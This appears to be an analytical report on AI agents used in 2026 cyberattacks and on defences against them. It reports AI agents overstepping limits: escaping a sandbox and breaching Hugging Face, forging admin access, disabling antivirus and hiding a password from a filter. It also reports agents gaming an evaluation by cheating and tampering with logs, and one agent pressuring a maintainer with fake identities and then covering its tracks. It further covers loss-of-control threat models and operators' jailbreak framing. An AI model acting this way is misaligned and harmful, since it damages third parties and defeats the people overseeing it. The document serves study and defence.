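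Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the attack looks distinctly unskilled, according to Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). The security company ZeroFox also considers agents' attack code unreliable and likely to produce ransom demands that don't work. The victim still lost its data, but an agent's ability to destroy a database doesn't mean it can run a profitable crime.

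Mining is simpler in this respect because the victim does not have to pay or even notice. The operators can also write their own payment address into the miner in advance instead of relying on a model to supply it.

An agent may also fail to break in. On 30 July, Unit 42 described an attacker in China who uses the name "knaithe". The attacker connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program, and gave the agent a task through Telegram. In a session on 7 May, the agent found 84 Langflow servers and identified one as vulnerable, but could not break in because the server lacked a setting the attack required.

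The agent then compared ten kinds of product and picked n8n, a program for automating routine tasks. A search engine listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, contacted roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. Its attack worked only on systems with a form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems without success, and the recovered record ends there.

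The same attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems manually, using conventional tools. Unit 42 treats this as a separate campaign, so the attacker was not finishing what the agent had started. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) reports more than 460 attempted targets and no autonomous break-ins. Both figures are correct, but the 460 include the manual work and cannot be used to calculate how often the agent failed.

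Unit 42 argues that the agent came close because it would have succeeded against servers with weaker settings. This is fair, but finding such servers was the agent's job. It chose n8n partly because the published attack code was popular, and noticed only later that the code needed an open form. A better model might have checked this first. Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of analysis in minutes is less convincing, since a person with a simple script could also check 40 servers quickly.

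Of these attacks, knaithe's is the most similar to the Skynet agent's task, because knaithe's agent was free to search the internet for any server it could break into. One failed session is weak evidence of what would happen over 100,000 steps, or with a stronger model. It does show that when an attack depends on particular settings, a list of thousands of possible targets can contain none that are vulnerable.

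While following a command, the agent also made its operator's whole working folder public, including keys, target lists and logs of the agent's attacks. Unit 42 found the folder, so it could read what the agent had done.

### How investigators recognise an agent

Investigators rarely have such a complete record. They usually see only commands arriving on a victim's computer and must work out whether a person, a script or a model produced them. Symantec faced this problem with a September 2026 attack on an American retailer, which it described on 12 November in *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*.

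On 22 September, the attackers typed short commands into the retailer's web server, made spelling mistakes and tried the same blocked program five times. The next day they submitted about 50 long scripts in two hours, with no typing errors. Half the scripts were more than 500 characters long, compared with an average of about 45 for the earlier commands. Some contained comments with reasoning about earlier results and a revised conclusion, which people seldom write in a command they will use only once. About ten minutes after first examining the retailer's monitoring software, the attackers had used it to reach a second server.

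Symantec has high confidence that an AI wrote the scripts, but only moderate confidence that a person passed them on. The scripts came at least seven seconds apart, and the attackers paused for two to eight minutes before changing strategy. These gaps would fit a person copying each result into a chatbot and pasting its answer back. The attackers stole credentials, but Symantec saw no theft of other data and no encryption.

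A slow agent could leave a similar pattern. In the attack on Hugging Face, the models took one action every 22 seconds on average, and a model may need longer to work out a new plan. Symantec's moderate confidence therefore seems about right.

The seven-second gaps also weaken one of Sysdig's arguments about JADEPUFFER. The attacker sent a correct and fairly complicated fix 31 seconds after a login failed. Clark argues that a person could not have understood the error and written the fix so quickly. But if Symantec is right about the retailer, a person could have pasted the error into a chatbot and sent back its answer in that time. The speed is therefore good evidence that a model wrote the fix, but weaker evidence that no person was passing messages between the model and the target.

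As further evidence, Sysdig recorded more than 600 different pieces of attack code in a short period, many with comments explaining the choice of target. The attacker also acted on text planted for an intruder to read, and Palisade's decoy uses a similar test. Clark's mention of planted text suggests the first server was a honeypot, which would explain why Sysdig could record the attack in such detail.

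Anthropic's timing evidence from 2025 is harder to explain without an agent. The company saw thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is too fast for a person to relay. The model also read much more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files. Model providers are better placed to gather such evidence because they can see the requests themselves, while most security companies see only the effects.

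| Attack | Source of the model | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Anthropic accounts, later banned | Chose targets, approved break-ins and data theft | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Credential theft reported by Google, April–June 2026 | An AI coding chatbot | Supplied a prompt and agent instructions | Thousands of credentials stolen |
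| knaithe's agent, May 2026 | DeepSeek's own service | Set the task | No break-ins |
| Sysdig's attack tool, June 2026 | An exposed Ollama server | Built and revised the tool | Attacks on practice targets only |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Unknown | Chose the victim, set up servers | Databases destroyed |
| US retailer, September 2026 | Unknown | Probably relayed each command | Credentials stolen, other servers reached |

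Agents with more autonomy did not reliably achieve more. knaithe's agent had the most autonomy but achieved the least, while the retailer's attackers made rapid progress with a person probably handling every command. But the six cases involved different models, targets and starting points, so they can't show whether human supervision caused the better results.

Only Sysdig's attack tool is known to have run on an exposed model, and it had no real targets. Most of the evidence that agents can carry out large attacks therefore comes from attackers with access to commercial models. These cases are a reasonable guide to what the Skynet agent could do if it reached such a model through an open gateway or a stolen key. They are a much weaker guide to what an agent could do running on a small model in someone's home.

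### Which findings others have confirmed

All six reports come from companies that sell security products or AI models, and frightening stories about AI attackers are good publicity for them. Palo Alto Networks ends its account of knaithe with a list of its own products, and Anthropic argues that the abilities behind the 2025 attack make Claude crucial for defence. These companies also have records that nobody else can see, so their account is often the only one available.

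Brandefense (2026) points out that the JADEPUFFER case rests on a single company's report, which no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed. Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign doesn't name the victims or list addresses or other technical traces that would let another company look for the same attackers.

Other companies have confirmed parts of some cases. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from knaithe and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. In July, Microsoft had already published a report on stealing through hotel internet connections, a method used by the suspected Russian group that Anthropic described. These findings support the claims that the attackers exist and used some of the methods described, but they do not verify how much work an agent did alone.

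Some details are more credible because they do not suit the company reporting them. Unit 42 disclosed that the "autonomous" agent it described broke into nothing, when it could have emphasised only the number of attempted targets. Symantec did not call the retailer's attacker an autonomous agent, though that would have made a better headline less than a month after its Skynet report. Anthropic disclosed that its own product had helped spies and had given them false information.

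### Whether such attacks are becoming more common

Individual cases cannot show how attackers normally use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most users wanted help preparing for attacks, and in 69% of the accounts they used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware. They used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network in only 54 accounts (6.5%).

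The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The risk score combines the threat posed by the user, the help Claude gave and the actual or possible harm, so a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users ask for help inside networks that those users had already entered.

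The 832 accounts are not a random sample of attackers, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify and cannot see people who use other companies' models or run their own. Someone using an exposed Ollama server, for example, would not appear in the data. The data end in March 2026, before any of the 2026 attacks in the table, so the 6.5% may already be too low.

Symantec reports dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September. That is a sharp increase, but "AI-assisted" includes attacks like the one on the retailer, in which a person probably handled every command. Part of the increase may also be due to investigators becoming better at recognising text written by a model.

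Google goes further in the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Mancini (2026) quotes the company's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" in *Google*, an article for The Hill. Google places the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

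The definition describes less autonomy than the slogan implies, because a human is still involved. Google does say that attackers have fully automated one kind of work. Their agents watch for software updates, work out which flaw an update fixes and build an attack on that flaw. This leaves owners less time to install the update. But building the attack is only one part of a break-in, so this is consistent with Google's statement that people remain involved in the break-in as a whole.

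John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That covers any use of AI, which could include translating an email. In November he said that autonomous attacks exploit known, unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, without relying on groundbreaking methods. If the Skynet agent worked, it would also fit that description.

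### Whether beginners can now do the same

Other companies share Symantec's view that such agents reduce the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic wrote in September that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's report as evidence that state-sponsored hackers had lost their advantage in skill over lone criminals. Clark drew a similar conclusion from JADEPUFFER. But these companies mostly learn about an attacker's skill from the attack itself, so it is hard to separate what the person knew from what the model supplied.

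The research organisation RAND ran a study for the UK's AI Security Institute to test whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants attempted three practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. About half, chosen at random, had access to leading AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

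Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. AI mainly helped novices understand the task and get started. The models' safeguards blocked at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. Attackers can avoid some refusals by using an exposed model without safety limits.

RAND's participants used chatbots, which leave the person to carry out the attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) instead gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. It solved each one in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

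This is strong evidence that a beginner could complete attacks that were out of reach a few months earlier. But the study did not repeat the trial with beginners, who might have trouble installing the agent or recognising that it was stuck. The practice systems also had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people may soon be able to break into many out-of-date systems, if they can't already.

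A three-day Hack The Box contest between 120 teams that used agents and 958 human-only teams gave a less favourable result for beginners. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but less skilled teams had weaker results, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The results came out in March, before RAND's test with newer models. Teams that chose to use agents may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

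Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of Anthropic's risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and a beginner can make an alarming request without breaking into anything.

The evidence that AI reduces the skill attackers need is therefore stronger for breaking into neglected servers than for running a whole criminal operation. ZeroFox had not yet seen ready-made agents for such attacks on sale when it wrote about JADEPUFFER, although Anthropic reported in September that anyone could download free frameworks that do much of the same work. The Skynet agent was supposed to target vulnerable servers, where a capable model would help a beginner most. But a beginner who hijacked a small model at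 random could not expect the results that RAND got from Claude.

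## Whether "rogue" describes this agent

The headline of Fadilpašić's article calls the Skynet agent "rogue". Three months earlier, Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* used the same word for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the Skynet agent's operators wanted it to break into strangers' servers, while OpenAI wanted its agents to complete a test and did not want them to attack another company.

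### Three meanings of the word

"Rogue" can refer to ordered harm, in which an agent attacks somebody because its operators told it to, or to overreach, in which it does something they did not request and would not have allowed. The most alarming meaning is loss of control, in which nobody, not even its operators, can stop the agent or change what it does.

An AI agent can overstep its instructions while its user still has control of it, as a small case from August 2026 shows. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found that the booking system let any user cancel another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list. The man had not asked for that, but he could still have switched the assistant off.

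*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who says agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly include. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, since agents are useful because they choose steps that nobody listed. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow would count as rogue if it checked the server's disk without being told to. A better test is whether the person in charge would have forbidden the step.

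By that test, the Skynet agent is a case of harm its operators ordered. Its instructions were to carry out the attacks and to continue without asking. Nobody has reported it doing anything its operators would have objected to, so there is no basis for calling it disobedient. This is only weak evidence that it reliably obeys, though, because the decoy never gave it an action to take.

### The best case for calling it rogue

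The word does fit in some ways. No human approves the agent's steps, and its planning runs on machines that its operators do not own. If the agent hijacked a university's model, then from the university's point of view that model would have gone rogue, because it would be planning break-ins for strangers against the university's wishes and perhaps also against the rules its developer had trained into it.

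However, the same is true of any hijacked computer. A company's web server that mines Monero for a criminal is also working against its owner, and security researchers call it infected rather than rogue. The operators also chose to let the agent act without human approval, so its doing so does not show that it turned against them.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure its models' maximum ability, OpenAI (2026) had made them less likely to refuse such work. It ran them in an isolated environment, where they could install software packages through an internal server but could not otherwise use the internet.

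The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to help them reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, broke into its systems and took solutions from its main database. OpenAI had asked for hacking, so the methods were roughly what it wanted to see, but the agents overreached by targeting Hugging Face and stealing the answers.

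Three outside researchers later spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Redwood Research, one of the two organisations behind the investigation, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently took no part.

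The attack grew out of cheating. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym in only four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. This fits OpenAI's description of its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. The test rewarded a high score, and the agents pursued one in ways that defeated the test's purpose.

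One episode looks more like loss of control. OpenAI's staff wiped the message board, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. Press accounts disagree about how deliberate the wipe was. Axios reports that researchers were repairing an outage and did not know the board existed. If so, the agents restored a broken channel rather than defying an order. OpenAI eventually stopped them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal prototype that the company never meant to release and has since deactivated and encrypted.

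The technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, also calls the attack "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The Skynet agent, by contrast, had its operators' permission for everything it did.

### The AI Security Institute's test

Later in July, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 122 runs with seven models, the institute gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. It let the agents download tools from the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

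AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and in many cases affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

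That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but by then the activity had gone on for three days.

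The test was partly to blame. In several runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents overreached even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI also can't tell how far the agent treated its targets as part of the simulation, and the evidence from its analysis so far is mixed. If the agent mistook a real maintainer for a character in an exercise, it mainly failed to understand its situation. It would be much more worrying if the agent recognised that the maintainer was a real person and carried on.

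### Office tasks that turned into attacks

Both of those tests asked for hacking, so it is less surprising that the hacking spread beyond them. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the security company Irregular instead gave office tasks to agents built on standard models. The agents worked on a simulated company's network, and their instructions did not mention security or hacking.

In one experiment, a lead agent sent another to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The second agent did not have permission to open it, but the lead agent would not accept that as a reason for failure, and the second agent eventually forged an administrator's access. In another, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware. When the antivirus program blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password, turned the protection off and downloaded the file.

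The remaining experiment is a less convincing case of overreach because a malicious user wanted the harm, even though the company using the agents did not. The user asked two agents that were drafting social media posts to write one containing login credentials. After the company's filter blocked the first draft, the agents hid a password in the text in a form the filter did not recognise.

Irregular reports such behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs". That phrase is vague, so the experiments are better evidence that overreach can happen than of how often it does. They are more useful for understanding its causes. The instructions used ordinary motivational language, such as telling agents that a task was urgent or that they should find a way past errors. Agents with broad tools then treated a security barrier as another error to get past.

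The Skynet agent also had instructions to persist. In an office, such instructions can lead an agent to exceed limits its employer takes for granted. The Skynet agent's operators had no such limits in mind, so it would be obeying them if it behaved the same way.

### How ordered harm could become loss of control

An agent that starts out following criminal orders could still escape its operators' control. A March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents treats this as a separate risk from the harm such agents could do as tools. The agents it describes are far more capable than anything Symantec captured. They could run, without supervision, the sort of operation that now takes ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million.

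Operators might lose control of such an agent because it departs from its goals, because an enemy takes it over, or because many agents interact in ways that nobody predicted. The Hugging Face attack has elements of the first and third. But an agent that escapes control for a day is not necessarily a lasting threat. To become one, it would have to support itself, keep to its aims without supervision, and withstand attempts to shut it down or reprogram it. According to the report, early agents might fail to cover their costs and stop operating.

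| What a lasting loss of control would require | Evidence in the Symantec case |
|---|---|
| Computers and connections that the agent maintains itself | None; the operators' program runs the tools |
| Coordination among many copies of the agent | Tools for controlling a botnet, but no sign of cooperating agents |
| Processing power and money | Orders to use strangers' models, steal keys and mine; no sign that the agent could spend the proceeds |
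| Ways to avoid detection and shutdown | Some concealment from victims, but no means of resisting the operators |
| The ability to adapt and improve | Not tested |
| Stable aims without supervision | Not tested |
| Operators who cannot or will not stop it | None |

Processing power is the strongest entry in the table. An agent that uses strangers' models to plan needs no income to pay for them, so LLMjacking reduces one of the main obstacles to a self-supporting agent. In the laboratory, the Toronto worm reduced that obstacle further by setting up its model on captured machines.

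Takeover by an outsider is the route to losing control that best fits the Skynet agent. Anyone who answers in place of a real model, as Symantec's decoy could have done, can influence the attack until the operators notice and end the run.

The operators might also get arrested or lose interest while the program is running. Nobody would then be supervising the agent, but the company that hosts the program could still turn it off. To keep running after that, the agent would have to move its program to machines that no single company controls, and the published accounts describe no instruction to do so.

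A program can spread widely without disobeying its instructions. The Morris worm was following its code in 1988 when it infected roughly a tenth of the machines then on the internet within a day. Stuxnet, which its makers aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, was also following its code when it spread to computers in several other countries. An obedient agent that could copy itself widely would therefore be more dangerous than a disobedient one confined to a single server.

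The March report estimates, by rough extrapolation, that highly autonomous attack agents will arrive between 2028 and 2030. They may arrive sooner. Four months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents were dividing up work and restoring their own communications, two of the abilities such agents would need. According to the report, companies and police could probably contain a population of rogue agents, much as they contain cybercriminals now, unless the agents learned to improve themselves quickly or found a government willing to shelter them.

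### Who is responsible

When an agent is ordered to cause harm, responsibility lies with whoever gave the order. This is hard to apply in practice to the Skynet agent because nobody has identified its operators. Calling the agent rogue draws attention away from them and towards the software.

Overreach is harder to judge. Nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue after responders traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network.

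A company can be negligent without being malicious. Tuquero reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and, with 14 others, asked it to preserve documents about the attack. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for a system of accountability for what agents do. "They're created by humans and they're tasked by humans", he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

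### Whether better-aligned models would help

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Overreach is largely a problem of alignment. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A model that treated another company's database as off limits would not have needed such strong containment.

Whether "rogue" describes the Skynet agent depends on whose intentions the model follows. In Tuquero's article, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University points out that developers train models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems. A model that followed instructions more faithfully would serve the agent's operators better, but it would have to refuse their instructions to protect anyone else.

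The operators had prepared for that. Markovic reports that their instructions described reading secret files as routine development work. The instructions also cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, for whom refusing would be a betrayal. A model that refused despite these instructions could block the attack at a gateway to a commercial provider. Refusal would be less effective with self-hosted models, since the operators could switch to one with weaker safeguards or none.

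The remedies differ in the same way. Owners can hinder ordered harm by closing their endpoints, and police can pursue the people behind it. Overreach calls for narrower permissions, live monitoring and clear rules about when an agent must stop, which Irregular recommends for anything involving authorisation, security controls or sensitive data. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security measures alone can prevent similar incidents as agents improve. To counter loss of control, people would need a reliable way to shut an agent down and cut off its processing power.

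The distinction matters because it affects whether requiring human approval works as a safeguard. A rule that the assistant must ask before cancelling somebody's reservation would have protected the stranger on the waiting list. Such a rule is useless against the Skynet agent because its operators deliberately removed it.

### Whether dramatic labels mislead or warn

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the word "rogue" even for the summer's test incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific American, adding that talk of "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind an incident. Mitchell sees a more immediate danger in people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm. Martin similarly complains that commentators lump together different failures. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, whereas AISI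 had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Mitchell's point is stronger for the methods than for the targets. OpenAI asked for hacking, but not of Hugging Face, and in Irregular's first two experiments nobody asked for hacking at all. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks people should take the incidents "extremely seriously" because agents from several developers keep choosing approaches that nobody authorised. Hobbhahn says the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this but have not managed to.

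Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the attack's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. On this view, a dramatic word is useful if it makes people prepare while the damage is still small. That is a reasonable defence of "rogue" for agents that attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, even if the word suggests malice that the evidence doesn't support.

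The defence works less well for the Skynet agent, although the two kinds of case are connected. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to build groups of agents that deliberately work the way OpenAI's did by accident. If he is right, criminals will soon be able to order the kind of overreach seen in 2026. But Symantec's discovery is a warning about people with bad intentions and models that anyone can reach. The word "rogue" may lead someone who runs a model at work to worry that it will disobey, when it is more urgent to check whether strangers can give it instructions.

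## What owners, providers and governments can do

To make money, the Skynet agent has to find a model that answers, keep using it, break into somebody else's server, and stay there long enough to steal credentials or mine cryptocurrency. Blocking any one of these steps stops that attack, but no single party can block them all.

| What the agent needs | What would deny it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
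| A model that answers strangers | A private address, a login | The model's owner, the software's maker |
| Continued use of a paid account | Spending limits, abuse detection, cancelled keys | The account holder, the provider |
| A model willing to help | Refusals | The model's developer |
| A vulnerable server | Software updates | The server's owner |
| Time to steal and mine | Outbound restrictions, detection | The server's owner |
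| Operators who remain free | Investigations and lawsuits | Police, courts, companies |

The fullest list of advice to accompany Symantec's findings appeared in Taiwan, in 商傳媒's *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026). It advises people who run AI services to protect their endpoints, treat API keys as high-value credentials, restrict outbound connections, give agents as little access as possible and have a human review sensitive actions. The article attributes this advice to "security experts" rather than to Symantec, so some of it may not be Symantec's own.

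### Closing the endpoint

The most reliable measure is to take the model off the public internet. Somebody who uses Ollama on a single computer can leave its default setting alone. A firm that needs its model in two offices can put it on a private network that staff must log in to before their computers can contact the model. A gateway that serves only internal applications rarely needs a public address.

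If outsiders have to reach the model, its owner can require a key. This is weaker protection than a private network, because some of the MCP servers that Padilla tested had empty or easily guessed keys, and attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM that they can use without logging in. A private network keeps strangers away from a gateway even if the gateway has such a flaw.

Neither measure helps with a model that everybody has forgotten. A company can look for its own addresses in the searchable lists that attackers use, and should probably do so regularly, since one developer can put a new test system online in an afternoon. Home users are harder to help. An internet provider could warn them, but the warning would have to reach the person who installed the model, and that person would have to understand it.

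Closing an endpoint protects its owner but barely slows the agent, which needs only one capable model at a time. If owners closed half of the roughly 23,000 Ollama servers that SentinelLABS repeatedly observed, the agent would still have more than 11,000 to try. The supply of free models will shrink only if a great many owners close their endpoints.

### Keys, spending limits and odd requests

Anyone who obtains an API key can use the service on its owner's account. According to The Hacker News, thieves get keys through phishing, leaked source code, badly configured systems and code that websites send to visitors' browsers. Some keys were in public code repositories on GitHub. Owners can reduce the damage by keeping keys out of code and giving each application its own key, so they can cancel one without shutting down the other applications.

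Credentials that expire quickly also help, because an hour-old credential that a thief finds in a log may no longer work. Six security agencies from five countries recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

Cancelling a stolen key does not remove an intruder who is still inside the system that issues the credentials. Google saw intruders use compromised accounts to generate new access keys, which also got them past multi-factor authentication, the extra check (such as a code sent to a phone) that many services require at login. So the owner also has to find every key and account the intruder created.

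In principle, spending limits work even if the owner never notices the theft. But many "budgets" only send a warning, and IBM's *Security Intelligence* podcast reports that some victims' bills exceeded their usage caps. Delayed billing data could be one reason. In the worst incidents Google saw, intruders spent $100,000 a day. At that rate, if the system that enforces the cap runs six hours behind, the bill can exceed the cap by $25,000. A limit on requests per minute reacts faster because a gateway can count requests as they arrive.

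Under a strict cap, the shop's help page stops working once a thief has used up the month's allowance. Some companies will prefer to risk a large bill, especially if their customers depend on the service.

Caps are also better at stopping resellers than at stopping an agent like Skynet. One agent would cost about $265 a day, by the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that normally spends $5,000 a day might mistake that 5% rise for an ordinary busy day. Auth0, a company that sells login software, warns that thieves often use stolen keys in ways that look legitimate, and advises owners to learn their normal pattern of use first, including month-end peaks.

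The content of the requests would be much stronger evidence of hijacking than the bill. Few shops have a reason to send descriptions of 74 tools to their model, including tools for scanning the internet and controlling a botnet. To notice this, an owner has to record requests or have software inspect them. Any records will contain whatever employees and customers type, so they need protection too.

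The owner of a self-hosted model may have no bill to check for unexpected use. They can still limit how many requests each address may send and check whether the processor is busy at night, but owners careful enough to do this have probably closed the endpoint already.

### Limiting what an intruder can do next

Restricting outbound connections means limiting which other computers a server can contact. If a gateway needs to reach only three model providers, its owner can block all other outbound connections. If an intruder then installs XMRig on the gateway, the miner cannot contact its mining pool. This restriction could have prevented the mining on the gateway that Darktrace investigated in June.

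Blocking outbound traffic would not stop the Skynet agent from using the gateway's models to plan, because the agent opens the connection from outside and gets its answer back over that connection. The restriction protects a machine from becoming a miner or leaking its files, but only a closed endpoint or a working login keeps the agent from using its model.

Least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its task requires, matters most for systems that connect models to tools. The six agencies illustrate this with a fictional company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. If the agent had been able to read contracts but not change them,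 the attacker could have done much less damage.

The agencies also want a human to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records or making outside connections. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review, which is sensible because the miner script sent to Symantec's decoy would have erased logs.

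Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions would not stop the Skynet agent, but it could help a company whose own agent an outsider tries to take over, as somebody tried with the agent on Sekoia's decoy. An agent that takes one action every 22 seconds would produce about 164 requests an hour, though, and a person who has to answer that many will soon approve them out of habit. Approval works better if the company reserves it for a few serious actions. It fails if the intruder gains control of the server and can switch the check off.

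### The 2026 guidance on agents

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but many companies had already gone further. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, also separately told organisations to "start small" and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

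After the summer's incidents, in which agents took unauthorised actions, the NCSC added interim advice on 20 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it wants organisations to block an agent's network connections by default and allow only those it needs. It also wants them to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its link to the model. It warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model, and notes that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. OpenAI's agents found such a weakness when they escaped through an internal software server.

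Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, notes that most of these measures will be familiar to security teams. That is partly a strength, because companies can apply them with tools and staff they already have. Cunningham, who works for Darktrace, adds that approving an agent before launch is not enough, because its access and workload change once people start using it. Darktrace sells software for monitoring such changes, but the point holds for an agent that a company tested with ten documents and later connected to its whole archive.

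The guidance is for organisations that run agents for legitimate reasons. It can't change what criminals do, and it won't reach a student who has left Ollama open to the internet. It helps against the Skynet agent mainly because a company that follows it would have fewer unprotected systems, and fewer useful keys on each.

### Protecting the servers under attack

Website owners can defend themselves in much the same way whether a language model or a person chose the target. Symantec found no new techniques in the agent's instructions, so an update that fixes a flaw in the web frameworks Laravel or Django stops the agent as effectively as it stops a person. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), written for defenders who expect AI to uncover many more flaws, likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence.

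Faster attacks shorten the time an owner can safely wait to install updates. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, flaws attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch. That was already slow before attackers had agents like those Google described, which develop attacks from software updates. A company that installs updates once a month gives such an agent up to a month to find its unpatched systems.

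Some delay in updating is reasonable, since an update can break the software a business runs on and a small firm may have nobody to test it. A firm that can't update everything at once could start with the systems exposed to the internet. Governments can also set deadlines for updating their own systems. According to IBM's podcast, CISA was considering a shorter deadline for US federal agencies.

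Defenders also need to act quickly after a break-in. Darktrace's *ARTEX Shows Why Behavioral Security Matters in the AI Era* (2026) describes an open-source tool that lets a team of AI agents carry out an attack. In some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access, meaning control over important accounts or machines, in under three hours. At that speed, an attack on a Saturday night may be over before anyone reads the first alert.

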